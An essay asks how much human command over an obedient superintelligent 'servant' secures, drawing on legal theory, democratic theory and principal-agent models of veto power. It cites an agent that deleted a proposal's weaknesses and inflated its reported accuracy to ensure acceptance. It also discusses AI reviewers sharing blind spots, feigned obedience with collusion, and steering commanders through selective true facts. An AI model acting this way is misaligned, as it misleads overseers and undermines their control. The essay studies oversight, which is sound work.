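# What human command still secures when a superintelligence interprets the orders

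## What does it mean to command a servant that must interpret its orders?

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than any human in almost every kind of thinking. Much of the writing about such systems is about whether people could get one to obey them. But even a system that obeyed every order would have to decide many things on its own, because orders are short and the world is complicated. It's unclear how much the right to give the orders would then be worth. Lawyers and theologians argued over a version of this problem, involving judges and priests rather than machines, long before computers existed.

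A *servant* here is a superintelligence that tries to carry out its human commanders' orders. This makes the large assumption that it doesn't lie, stall or pursue some project of its own, and several arguments about command change if it does. An *order* is an instruction that the commanders mean the servant to act on. A *gap* is a choice that an order leaves to the servant. The servant settles a gap by *interpretation*, which means deciding which of the acts that fit the order's words will count as carrying it out. A useful comparison is the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen's view, as Stanley L. Paulson describes it, that a general legal rule is a frame. A scholar can list the readings that fit inside the frame, and an official then picks one.

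Suppose the elected assembly of a river basin gives a servant a single order, "end water shortages within ten years". The order rules out sitting idle or taking thirty years, but the servant could still build dams, raise the price of water until people use less, pay farmers to switch crops, or move the villages that stand where a reservoir would go. Each of these involves thousands of smaller choices, such as which valley to flood, what a hospital pays compared with a golf course, and how much a family gets for its orchard.

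Even the word "shortage" leaves a gap for the servant to fill. To an economist, a shortage exists when people want to buy more at the current price than is for sale. A servant could end that kind of shortage in a week by letting the price rise until poor people could no longer afford to wash. Nobody in the assembly meant that, and a servant that tries to obey would know it. It is harder to say what the assembly meant about the river's fish, because most members probably never thought about them.

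Existing AI agents run into gaps in orders far smaller than this one. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes instructions whose meaning depends on one verb. "Finalize" could mean save or send. "Clear" could mean archive, delete, publish or resolve some notifications. In a group of five such cases, the agents never pointed out the ambiguity before acting. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a worse failure. A user asked an agent running on GPT-5 to ensure that a proposal would be accepted, and the agent deleted the section on weaknesses and raised the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%, when it could have polished the grammar. These failures are hand-picked, and newer models have replaced GPT-5. A superintelligence might fill the same gaps well, but it would still have to fill them because they come from the wording of the orders.

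### From gaps to the servant's judgment

The worry about command can be put as a short argument:

1. An order settles only a few of the choices that carrying it out requires.
2. For most of the remaining choices, only the servant can see the options and compare them.
3. Where neither the order nor the commanders' own comparison settles a choice, the servant's judgment does.
4. So the servant's judgment settles most of what happens.

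Nothing here requires disobedience. The servant can be as loyal as anyone likes and the conclusion still goes through, if the premises hold.

Orders settle few of the choices needed to carry them out, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the water plan comes down to 40 yes-or-no choices, which makes 2^40 possible plans, or about 1.1 trillion. Each clause that settles one choice halves that number, so ten more clauses still leave about a billion plans. A real basin would involve thousands of such choices, and a six-word order can't settle them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^24 six-word messages, enough to settle about 80 choices, and only if the assembly and the servant share a perfect code.

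Writers on law reached the same conclusion without the arithmetic. In *Tho the King may be entrusted with the power of chusing Judges*, a chapter of his *Discourses Concerning Government*, the English republican Algernon Sidney conceded that no law can cover every case so fully that it leaves nothing to the judges. In *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes thought that people misread a short law because a word or two has several meanings, and that a long law is worse because it contains many more such words.

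The assembly could try to fix all 40 choices at once by ordering the *cheapest* plan that ends the shortages and letting the facts of the basin determine the rest, but "cheapest" has gaps of its own (cheapest for whom, and at what price for a drowned graveyard?). If the assembly instead wrote a perfectly exact formula, the servant would have no discretion left, only a calculation to do. Nobody in the assembly could do that calculation, though, so the members would find out what they had ordered only when the servant told them. To them, a complete order can look much the same as one that lets the servant decide everything.

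That argument assumes that only the servant can compare the options, which is too strong. Members know which valley their parents came from and what an orchard means to the people who planted it. The servant could also ask them. To use invented numbers again, if there were 10,000 choices and the assembly gave each one ten minutes, it would finish in about 208 eight-hour days, which is a feasible working year. At a million choices, the same pace would take about 80 years. The choices also interact, so an answer about one dam can undermine an earlier answer about crop prices, and the members would be weighing options that the servant had found and summarised for them. Asking does return some choices to the assembly, but the servant mostly picks which ones, unless the assembly already knows what it wants to hear about.

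An order that leaves a point open doesn't necessarily leave it to the servant's own judgment, because the commanders may still have wishes about it. In *A Realist Conception of Law*, the American jurist John Chipman Gray compares people who work without detailed instructions. A good cook boils eggs to suit her master's taste. A great painter decorating a church wall isn't supposed to guess what the churchwardens would like, so the finished picture is not their "creature". Gray says one might fairly call it theirs if the painter did devote his efforts to working out what would please them.

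A servant could behave like the cook and fill each gap with whatever the assembly would want there. The assembly would then have some claim to be the author of the result, even though it specified almost nothing in its six words. This is a good reply to the argument, but it applies only where the assembly has wishes. Gray also describes an architect who puts up a staircase the way he always does, for a client who probably never considers that it could go up any other way. Gray finds it strained to call that staircase the client's creation. Many gaps in a water plan are like the staircase, in that the assembly has no wishes about them. When Hobbes's ambassador lacks instructions on some point, he must do what reason tells him is best for his sovereign's interest. He acts loyally, but the reasoning is still his own.

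The conclusion also depends on counting every choice equally. The order did settle that the servant should end the shortages rather than sell the river, and that choice may matter more than ten thousand decisions about pipes. How much the order secures depends on how much of the value lies in the goal rather than in how it is reached.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They use the distinction to model a boss who approves proposals she can't assess. The river-basin assembly has all the formal authority, but if the argument from gaps is sound, the servant has most of the real authority.

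### Hoadly's dictum

On 31 March 1717 Benjamin Hoadly, Bishop of Bangor, preached *The Nature of the Kingdom, or Church, of Christ* before the king at St James's. He argued against clergymen who claimed authority over Christ's law. Hoadly held that "whoever hath an absolute Authority to interpret any written, or spoken Laws" is "truly the Law-giver, to all Intents and Purposes", not "the Person who first wrote, or spoke them".

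Gray later quoted the line to show that courts make law. He argued that if whoever has absolute authority to interpret the law is the lawgiver, then a body that can say what the law is must even more clearly be one. He leaves out the sermon's next passage, which matters more to a servant's commanders than the line he quotes.

In ordinary human societies, Hoadly says, people other than the legislators may have to interpret the laws. This need not cause harm, because the legislators see what goes on in the world, can "resume the Interpretation into their own Hands", and will step in when they have to. The interpreters' authority is therefore not absolute, and the legislators remain the legislators. On Hoadly's account, Christ has not stepped in since he first gave his law, so any absolute interpreters of it would reign in his place.

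Like a parliament, the assembly is present and can issue a new order whenever it likes, but like an absent king, it has trouble seeing what goes on. A member can watch a dam rise in one valley without knowing what a dam in the next valley would have done, and it is difficult for the assembly to take back the job of interpreting its order when it cannot follow the plan. Hobbes also feared a crafty interpreter, through whom "the interpreter becomes the legislator", but he thought the sovereign could always resolve difficulties in the law, since the sovereign knows what the law was for. The assembly knows what its order was for, but not which plan serves that purpose.

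Hoadly goes further and says that the interpreters rule "whether They happen to agree with Him, or to differ from Him". Taken at face value, this would mean that a servant which guessed the assembly's wishes perfectly would still be the real ruler of the basin. But "happen to agree" describes a coincidence, and Gray's cook doesn't agree with her master by coincidence, since she changes the dinner when his taste changes. A servant that tries to obey would track the assembly's wishes in the same way, so Hoadly's claim looks too strong wherever there are wishes to track. It still applies to the staircases, and it applies in full if the servant is not really trying to obey and merely finds the assembly's wishes convenient for now.

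Later writers on law mostly accept the dictum only in part. Peter Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, says that interpretation indisputably makes law, but notes that many would still call the legislator a lawgiver. Endicott (2024), in *Authentic Interpretation*, traces an old view, held by Justinian, Aquinas, Hobbes and Bentham among others, that lawmakers should interpret their own laws. England began to move away from this view in the early seventeenth century by giving interpretation to independent courts, and Endicott finds cogent reasons for the change. The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart granted that judges create rules at the margins but, as *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains, denied that this turns a court into a game of "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer says it is.

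That is reasonably reassuring about judges. How far it should reassure the assembly depends on how much its order settles and how much it leaves to the interpreter. Hart's judges decide the unclear cases under a large body of rules, and they are about as clever as the people who wrote it. The river order is six words long and leaves nearly everything about the basin's future open to interpretation.

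### Genies, sovereigns and a test

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes genies from sovereigns in his book *Superintelligence*. A genie, as Katja Grace summarises him in her reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15*, carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, pursuing objectives that may be very long-range. The servant is a genie because it waits for orders, but if an order takes ten years to carry out, the servant spends most of a decade acting much as a sovereign would.

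Bostrom thinks the line between a genie and a sovereign is a fine one. Someone could build a sovereign whose goal was to obey the spirit of the commands people would have given a genie. And a superintelligent genie could often predict the next command, so it's hard to say what anyone gains by making it wait. Grace asks how useful it is to have a say in what a genie does, compared with having a sovereign, if the genie tries hard to listen. She doubts that having a say helps much when the genie misunderstands people's values. The future is too big to describe in full, so the genie must summarise it, and if it doesn't know where it has gone wrong, it won't know which details to point out.

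Her question generalises into a test for any human power over the servant. The test compares two basins that differ only in whether the assembly has that power. The servant is the same in both, with the same abilities, knowledge and disposition. Any resulting difference between the basins is what the power secures.

Suppose the power is to set the deadline. If the servant would have chosen ten years anyway, the water arrives on the same day in both basins. If it would have chosen thirty, because slow construction is cheaper, the power provides up to twenty years without shortages, at some extra cost. The assembly can't be sure which servant it has, so it should make the comparison for every servant it might plausibly have, not just the one it hopes for. Each comparison should hold the servant fixed, so that it doesn't attribute the effects of the servant's good nature to the power. A power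 can also make a difference without being used, since a servant that thinks the assembly might bring the deadline forward could favour small dams that it can finish early.

The difference, where there is one, can take four forms, and people arguing about command often slide between them.

A power over the servant can lead to better outcomes, such as more water, fairer prices and fewer families having to move. It can also protect against bad outcomes, even when it lowers the average. Suppose, using invented values, that the servant's plan is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 to the basin if the assembly lacks a certain power, and 40 or 50 if the assembly has it. The power lowers the average from 50 to 45 but raises the worst case from 0 to 40. Whether the assembly should want the power depends on how much it fears the worst case.

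Command might also secure a person's standing among other people. A villager whose house the reservoir will flood may care whether the decision came from people who had to treat her as one of themselves or from a system that arranged her life kindly and well. The worry about domination, which means being subject to a power to interfere that one does not control, is a worry about this standing. Finally, command might secure someone to answer for the result, a person who would have to explain why the dam went where it did and whom the basin's residents could vote out if the explanation was poor. Two basins could have the same dams and prices and still differ in whether the villager has that standing or anyone to hold responsible.

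## Does choosing the goals keep humans in charge?

The power to set the goal looks like the most valuable power the assembly could hold over its servant. The argument from gaps rests on the number of choices, nearly all of which the servant makes. But people don't usually think that whoever makes the most choices is in charge. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to go to the airport makes one decision, and the driver makes several hundred about lanes, gears and side streets, yet the passenger decides where they go. On this view, whoever sets the ends governs, because ends (what to achieve) matter more than means (how to achieve it).

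The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in his theory of democracy that citizens are still "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's aims and the rest of the system pursues those aims faithfully and as well as it can. He doesn't expect them to master policy on top of their work and families. Citizens choose the aims because people disagree so much about basic values that no society has a publicly accepted expert on them. The hard part for a human bureaucracy is pursuing those aims faithfully. A superintelligent servant by definition tries to do this, so Christiano's theory may fit it better than it fits a government department.

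A few choices could settle most of a plan's value. Suppose the water plan comes down to ten choices, and the best possible outcome is worth 100 points to the assembly. Each choice is worth the points the basin would lose if someone got it completely wrong, and the points add up. Whether the river keeps running to the sea is worth 40 points, whether any village has to move is worth 30, and the other eight choices share the remaining 30. If the assembly settles the first two and leaves the rest to the servant, it has made a fifth of the choices and settled 70 per cent of the value. The basin would keep those 70 points even if the servant got everything else wrong.

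The assembly's goals settle 70 points but may add fewer, because the servant would still do something about the river and the villages without those goals. If it would get each one right nine times out of ten on its own, setting the goals adds only 7 points on average. Goal-setting improves outcomes most when the servant is bad at guessing what people want, and a superintelligence might be good at it.

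### Knowing which choices matter

The assembly in the example also knew which two choices were together worth 70 points, and a real assembly might not. If it picked two of the ten blindly, it would settle 20 points on average, in proportion to its share of the choices. Of the 45 possible pairs, 28 include neither of the important choices. The members could spend a month debating where to put the dam and overlook a decision about pumping rates, in an appendix, that would turn the wells salty in thirty years.

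An obedient servant would presumably point to the appendix. But how important a choice is depends partly on how much the assembly would mind each result, and the servant would have to guess that. The servant would then be deciding which choices reach the assembly, and setting the agenda is itself a large power.

Jason Brennan, another political philosopher, makes a similar point against Christiano in *Values-Only Voting?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017). People can't choose sensibly between protecting the environment and economic growth until they know roughly how much of one they would have to give up for the other, and finding that out takes social science. The assembly can't really say whether it wants the river to reach the sea until it knows whether it would lose 1 per cent of the harvest or half of it.

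Christiano accepts part of this. He says that the aims have to be reasonably determinate, and that citizens must decide how to trade them off when they conflict. An assembly with ten aims would need only nine exchange rates to do this if the rates never changed. But they do change, since moving a tenth village is worse when nine have already been moved. If each aim could stand at just three levels (bad, middling or good), there would be 59,049 combinations, each with its own nine rates. Nobody will fill in that table, so the servant would have to extrapolate from a few answers. It might do this well, but it would still be deciding most of the trade-offs for the citizens.

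The goal-setters also may not be able to tell whether they got what they asked for. Brennan points out that a yacht owner doesn't need to know how to sail to see whether he has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti. But voters who elect a Full Employment Party and see unemployment double can't easily tell whether the party failed or did the best anyone could in a terrible year. An order to end water shortages within ten years is closer to the yacht case, because anyone can turn on a tap to check, while an order to keep the river healthy for the next century is closer to the election case.

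Christiano once thought it was enough for experts to actually pursue the citizens' aims. A critic, Prijić-Samaržija, persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable grounds for confidence that the experts are doing so. He thinks citizens can get those grounds without learning the science, because rival parties and experts with overlapping knowledge have reasons to expose each other's bad work, and citizens can listen for their warnings. A single superintelligence has no rival able to follow what it does, so nobody could give citizens those warnings.

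### Ends hidden in the means

In *Democratic Autonomy*, a book about how citizens can control unelected officials, the philosopher Henry Richardson rejects the assumption this argument has relied on so far, that ends can be neatly separated from means. According to Klosko's summary in *Democracy and Liberty* (2005), Richardson argues that a legislature can't state goals that are both definite enough to guide officials and flexible enough for circumstances it didn't foresee. Officials therefore determine the ends as well as the means, and to that extent their power over citizens is arbitrary, even when they intend only to carry out the law.

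American drug law, for example, lets officials approve only drugs that are "safe" and "effective". Dorf on Law's *Justifying the Administrative State -- and Congress* (2019) calls this a vague policy objective and asks what assures the public that the agency is using the best science to pursue it. Even perfect science couldn't settle whether a drug that cures a thousand people and kills one counts as safe.

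The river order has the same problem. No reservoir can guarantee water in every possible drought, so someone has to decide whether a dry month once in fifty years counts as ending the shortages. Reducing that to once in five hundred years might require flooding another valley. An engineer would call this figure a design standard and put it in the technical part of the plan, but choosing it means deciding how many people should lose their homes so that other people's taps run dry less often. In the ten-choice example, the 40-point choice may not look like a choice of ends.

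Richardson's remedy is to let citizens take part when officials write the detailed rules, and to have them debate a policy's ends as well as its means. American law already does some of this, since a 1946 act requires agencies to publish draft rules and accept comments. Klosko doubts that people would spend the time. Many legislators don't read the bills they vote on, and the rules run to tens of thousands of pages a year. A superintelligent servant would greatly weaken this objection. It could find the twenty places in its plan where values are at stake and explain each on a single page, though the assembly would have to trust that it had chosen the right twenty.

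In *What's So Rickety?*, Estlund (2005) asks why citizens should have a share in such decisions if nobody expects them to decide well. If fairness were the only point, he says, choosing policies at random would be just as fair. In the basin, this objection is strongest for pumping rates, which the members know almost nothing about, and weakest for the dry month and the drowned valley, where a good answer depends partly on what the members care about. So there seems to be a real case for letting the assembly choose the goals, wherever in the plan those choices arise.

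### Serving ants

All these examples involve things the assembly understands. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what happens when the commanders lack the concepts to say what they want. He can't give direct examples, because humans can think of any option they can describe. Instead he writes seven short memoirs by imaginary humans whose task is to do what ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts.

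In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. When a disease arrives, they have no idea what it is, and they keep building bridges while the colonies collapse. In other memoirs, they can study the world. In one, they learn that the disease is a fungus but may only pass on information, and the ants can't grasp what an infection is. In another, they may act only in ways that ants could recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal, and many colonies still collapse. When Conitzer gives the humans more freedom, those who get their satisfaction from killing anteaters cover the land with anteater farms to have plenty to kill.

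These failures weaken the case for goal-setting less than they might seem to. The ants do have the goal of staying alive, and an antifungal is a means to it. The colonies collapsed because the arrangement restricted the means. Humans build the anteater farms because they are chasing a badly chosen reward, and a servant that tried to do what its commanders meant wouldn't build them.

The last memoir is harder to answer. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that the ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. The Council gave up asking the ants long ago and now interprets their preferences, though its members disagree about how. Conitzer isn't sure there is a right answer, because an ant that understood spaceflight would be a very different creature. If the Council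 settled on maximising pleasure minus pain, he thinks, that choice would reflect its own ideas about what is good for ants more than anything the ants want. By Bishop Hoadly's standard, the Council is the lawgiver, because it decides what the ants' wishes mean.

Stating a goal can thus protect commanders from a harm they would recognise if they saw it, even when they could never have found the cure. It helps much less with possibilities that don't fit any idea they have. How much this matters depends on how far the servant's understanding exceeds people's. Humans, unlike ants, can learn what an infection is. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligence would understand nothing important that people couldn't learn with enough help, in which case they could still usefully weigh in on decisions. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of this, and notes that after a century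 physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics. Orders about homes, fish and drinking water look safe enough, but an order meant to last for centuries would probably run into the Council's problem.

### Someone else to read the order

The assembly might keep more control if the servant carried out the order but someone else had the final say on what the order meant. American courts have some experience with this, because Congress gives agencies vague goals and the courts must decide how much of the interpreting to leave to the agencies.

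Constitutional law can limit how vague a goal may be. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has let Congress hand power to an agency as long as the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is easy to pass, and the Court has accepted instructions as loose as regulating in the public interest. "End water shortages within ten years" would surely pass too. German constitutional law requires more. According to Klosko, statutes that let administrators write rules must state clear goals, apply to a clear subject and set definite limits on how officials could implement them. The river order doesn't specify permitted methods, so it would probably fail there. A rule like Germany's would make the assembly specify more, but the assembly still couldn't specify what it doesn't know.

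Another rule determines who decides what the goal means. The U.S. Supreme Court changed the American version of this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A fisheries agency had required Atlantic herring boats to pay up to $710 a day for onboard observers who collected data. The statute provided for such fees in some other fisheries but did not address them for Atlantic herring. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, courts had to accept an agency's permissible reading of a silent or ambiguous statute, even if they read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, and courts must now use their own judgment about whether an agency has stayed within its authority.

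In the basin, a *Chevron*-style reviewer would ask only whether the servant's reading of the order is permissible. Raising prices until poor families stop washing does end a shortage in the economist's sense, so this reviewer might approve the plan. A *Loper Bright*-style reviewer would look for the best reading and reject the plan. A reviewer who interprets the order independently can therefore block plans that fit its wording but defeat its purpose.

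Such a reader can say much less about which valley to flood. The blog post *Statutory Interpretation* (2024) quotes Chief Justice Roberts as writing that every statute, however impenetrable, must have "a single, best meaning". It's hard to believe that a six-word order has a single best meaning when it comes to the river's fish. The opinion, which the Cato Institute also quotes, allows that some statutes deliberately leave an agency flexibility through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In those cases a court enforces the limits of the agency's discretion and the agency chooses within them, which is where most of a water plan's decisions fall.

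Review also moves the power to interpret, but not necessarily back to the people who gave the order. Justice Elena Kagan complained in her dissent, which The New Republic quotes, that the majority had given itself "exclusive power over every open issue", no matter how much the issue depended on expertise. Separating interpretation from execution still helps if the executor has a reason to prefer convenient readings, as an agency short of money for observers does. A servant that tries to obey has no such reason, so review would mainly help the assembly by catching honest mistakes.

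Human reviewers would struggle to catch a superintelligence's misinterpretations of its orders. In *Loper Bright*, the U.S. Supreme Court required judges to interpret statutes independently, but an agency's view can still influence them if it is thorough, consistent and well reasoned. The Court quotes an older case that describes such a view as having "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". That distinction works when judges can assess the agency's reasons. If a superintelligence's reasons persuaded a human panel every time, the panel would have little independence in practice.

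### A second AI as the reviewer

A second superintelligence could understand the plan, check the pumping rates in the appendix, and tell the assembly in plain words where it would have interpreted the order differently. This would restore some of the rivalry and overlapping knowledge that Christiano relies on.

How much a reviewer adds depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the servant misreads one gap in ten and the reviewer misses one misreading in ten. If their errors are unrelated, one gap in a hundred stays wrong. Now suppose that eight of every ten misreadings come from a shared blind spot. The reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the others. About eight gaps in a hundred then stay wrong, compared with ten without a reviewer, so the assembly gains little by adding one.

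Shared blind spots are a realistic worry, since companies already build values into their AI systems before customers get them. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) uses the term "stacked delegation" for an organisation delegating judgment to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. Park tested GPT, Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before and one from after the training that fits a model to its vendor's chosen values. The tests included 20 business decisions with two options each, and varied the context in ways that could justify switching the recommendation. After the training, Llama was much less able to switch, and the commercial models were about as rigid or more so. In a separate ranking task, the training changed whose interests the model put first.

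Park also models how hard it is to argue a system out of its leaning. He treats the vendor's training as a budget for how far the system's behaviour can move from its default, measured in nats, a unit of information. A system that prefers an option 90 per cent of the time needs a budget of about 0.51 nats before it can become indifferent. At 99.9 per cent it needs about 2.76, more than five times as much. Prompts can move the system within its budget but can't enlarge it, so two copies of one model keep the same limits even if one is called the "executor" and the other the "reviewer". The evidence on commercial models is indirect, because their vendors don't release versions from before the training, and a superintelligence may be built quite differently. Even so, an assembly would be wise to get its reviewer from a different vendor.

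Even a reviewer from a separate vendor can check only the servant's reasoning, not its facts, if it sees the basin only through the servant's summaries. And where the assembly has no wish, even an independent reviewer can only add a second judgment to the first. That might still be useful, because a disagreement between two loyal and capable readers is good evidence that the order left the point open. The assembly could ask to decide those points itself. This is a fairly easy way to find choices that deserve its attention, though it would miss any on which the two systems happened to agree. The scheme also depends heavily on the assumption that both systems obey. Two systems that only pretended to obey might find it easier to agree with each other than with the assembly.

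### Whether the goals stay the humans' own

The assembly needs facts to choose its goals well, and it would get most of them from the servant. The argument that humans stay in charge by choosing the goals depends on those goals coming from the humans, so it matters how much a well-informed speaker can change their minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the issues themselves, prepared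 for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

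The AI systems were instructed to persuade by providing information, which is also what an obedient servant does when it briefs an assembly, although such a servant wouldn't campaign against its own commanders. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their conversation partner had lied or made things up. An obedient servant wouldn't lie, which removes part of the danger, but the assembly's members would have little ability to notice its mistakes.

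In another experiment, which measured behaviour, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted the participants in the attitude studies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This is decent evidence against the idea that one chat can rewrite someone's values. It is less reassuring for an assembly that hears from its AI every week, or one that votes on the day of the AI's briefing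 to build a dam that will stand for a century.

Being persuaded by facts doesn't necessarily mean losing control. A member who learns that the wells are turning salty and changes her mind has been well served, and the new goal is as much hers as the old one. Control is in doubt when the servant could have led the assembly to a different goal by presenting different facts, all of them true. Suppose, in another invented case, that 55 of the assembly's 100 members want to save a valley and 45 want to dam it. The servant knows forty relevant facts and has time to present ten. One set of ten would leave the vote as it is, while another would persuade six members to switch, giving the dam a majority. The servant's selection then decides the goal. Loyalty to the assembly's goal can't guide that selection, because the assembly hasn't yet decided what its goal is.

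The first AI could try to choose the ten facts that would bring the members closest to the view they would hold if they had heard all forty. That seems a sensible standard, and the second AI could help by presenting ten facts of its own. But only the two AIs could tell whether either had met the standard.

A goal that refers to what people want brings a further problem, since the servant can change what they want. Suppose the order is to make residents satisfied with their water supply. New pipes would raise satisfaction from 60 to 80 per cent for $100 million, while a year of friendly conversations promoting short showers would do the same for $1 million (the numbers are again invented). If the servant measures success by what residents want afterwards, it will choose the conversations. If it measures success by what they wanted at the start, it has to treat everything they later learn as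 a mistake. The assembly could instead say in advance which ways of changing people's minds it accepts, such as by allowing true information and forbidding flattery. The servant would still have to interpret "flattery", but it would be interpreting a wish that the members formed before it began to influence them.

As a simple precaution, the assembly could vote on its goals before and after the servant's briefing and publish both results. A change wouldn't prove manipulation, because good information ought to change some minds, but people would know how much the goals changed after the briefing. The assembly could also make the servant slow down. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to about 50 words every minute and a half, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, though those debaters still shifted people's views by almost ten points.

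## What does a veto secure against a servant that knows more?

The assembly could also require the servant to submit each plan for approval before building anything. A veto looks like a strong safeguard because it works even when the order was poor. If the assembly dislikes a plan, it can refuse, and the fallback, usually the status quo, stands. But the assembly would be judging plans it could never have written itself.

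Rulers have long had this difficulty with their officials. The German sociologist Max Weber compared a political master facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts. Officials may have substantial control over government even though they don't own the offices and equipment they work with. Aghion and Tirole credit Weber with this observation and build it into a model for calculating what a boss's right to decide is worth.

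### What the right to decide is worth

Suppose the assembly appoints a commissioner to rule on the servant's plans. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she is the boss, the servant is her subordinate, and they must choose among several projects that look alike at first. Doing nothing is worth 0, and some projects are so bad that neither of them would pick a project blindly.

The commissioner has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the servant has probability e. Her best project is worth B to her. The servant's favourite is worth aB to her on average, where a is the congruence between their interests. If a is 0.9, the servant's favourite gives her, on average, 90 per cent of her best payoff.

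If she keeps the right to decide, she picks her own favourite whenever she is informed. When she isn't, she approves whatever an informed servant proposes, because aB is better than nothing. Leaving out the cost of investigating, she can expect:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B

If she gives the right to the servant, it picks its own favourite whenever it is informed. When only she is informed, she suggests her favourite and the servant carries it out. She can then expect:

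e·a·B + (1 − e)·E·B

Keeping the right to decide is worth the difference between these amounts, which simplifies to:

E·e·(1 − a)·B

The right matters only when she and the servant both know the projects and disagree. If only the servant knows them, she would approve its choice anyway, and if only she knows them, it would take her advice.

As an invented example, suppose B is 100, the servant is always informed (e = 1), and congruence is 0.9. A commissioner who understands half the plans gets 95 if she keeps the right to decide and 90 if she gives it up, so the right is worth 5. A commissioner who understands one plan in fifty gets 90.2 if she keeps the right and 90 if she gives it up, so the right is worth 0.2. She is still well off, but almost all of what she gets comes from the servant's ability and goodwill.

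A small share of a large amount can still be worth having. If B were $100 billion, 0.2 per cent of it would be $200 million, which would pay for a very good commissioner's office. The commissioner could also concentrate her attention on a few decisions. Aghion and Tirole find that a boss should hand over decisions that matter little to her or on which she trusts the subordinate, and keep the rest. If she ignored the pipes and spent a year studying which valley to flood, she could raise E a lot for that one decision. As with the choice of goals, though, she would mostly have to ask the servant which decisions deserve her attention.

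Time pressure works against the commissioner. In a version of the model where a project loses value while the boss investigates it, Aghion and Tirole find that the boss gives urgent decisions only a cursory look. If the wells will run dry in a month, she can't spend a year studying the valley.

These calculations hold fixed how hard each side works, which leaves out much of what interested Aghion and Tirole. Close supervision makes a human subordinate put less effort into finding good projects, because he expects his boss to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole even find that a firm does best when its managers have slightly too many subordinates to supervise, because an overloaded boss can't interfere much. They note that a promise not to interfere would work better still, but nobody would believe it. A servant that tries to obey has no career to protect and presumably wouldn't put in less effort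 because it expected to be overruled. The commissioner can therefore look as closely as she likes, and the only drawbacks are the time she spends and any delay.

### When refusing everything pays

The formula assumes that an ignorant commissioner approves. Approval makes sense only if the servant's choices are good for her on average. Suppose the servant has misread the order so badly that its choices would average −50. She gets 0 by refusing everything, so her veto saves her 50 on average even if she doesn't understand a single plan. Aghion and Tirole allow for cases like this, in which a subordinate with the right to decide could impose very bad decisions.

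To save the 50, she has to know that she has a bad servant. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its choices average −50 and a 90 per cent chance that they average 90. Approving everything is then worth 76 on average, and refusing everything is worth 0. She should keep approving until she thinks the chance of a bad servant is above about 64 per cent, so her veto does nothing for her until she believes that the servant is probably ruining the basin.

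A warning might not be enough to change her mind. If an alarm goes off for 80 per cent of bad servants and 10 per cent of good ones, hearing it raises the chance that hers is bad from 10 per cent to about 47 per cent, and she should still approve. If only 2 per cent of good servants set it off, the chance rises to about 82 per cent, and she should refuse. So a blind veto can be valuable, but only if she also has fairly reliable evidence about the servant.

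The answer also depends heavily on how bad the worst case is. If a bad servant's choices would average −1,000, she should refuse everything once the chance of a bad servant passes about 8 per cent. At 10 per cent, she would refuse a servant that was very probably excellent. People who agree about the servant's likely character may still disagree about whether to use a blind veto, because they have different views of how much damage the servant could do.

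An ignorant commissioner can also use her veto to get evidence, as Aghion and Tirole describe in a footnote. Suppose she knows that one of three tempting projects would harm her, but not which one. She can refuse to approve anything until her servant shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project. This works only if she can check the evidence. She may never understand why one valley makes a better reservoir than another, but she could check that nobody lives below the planned waterline. An obedient servant would show her the evidence if she asked, so the threat of refusal helps most when she isn't sure that her servant is obedient.

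### When she can only say yes or no

So far the commissioner has had more than a veto, because when she was informed she could pick her own project. With only a veto, she can choose only between the servant's proposal and the fallback. In Aghion and Tirole's main case, the servant's favourite project is always worth something to her and the fallback is worth nothing, so she would accept the favourite even if she were perfectly informed. Her veto would then be worthless unless the threat of using it led the servant to propose something better.

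The standard analysis of that threat is the setter model, which comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). One side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and the other accepts it or keeps the fallback. Each side knows what the other wants. The original proposer was an official who wanted the largest budget that voters would approve (Rosenthal, 1990, *The Setter Model*).

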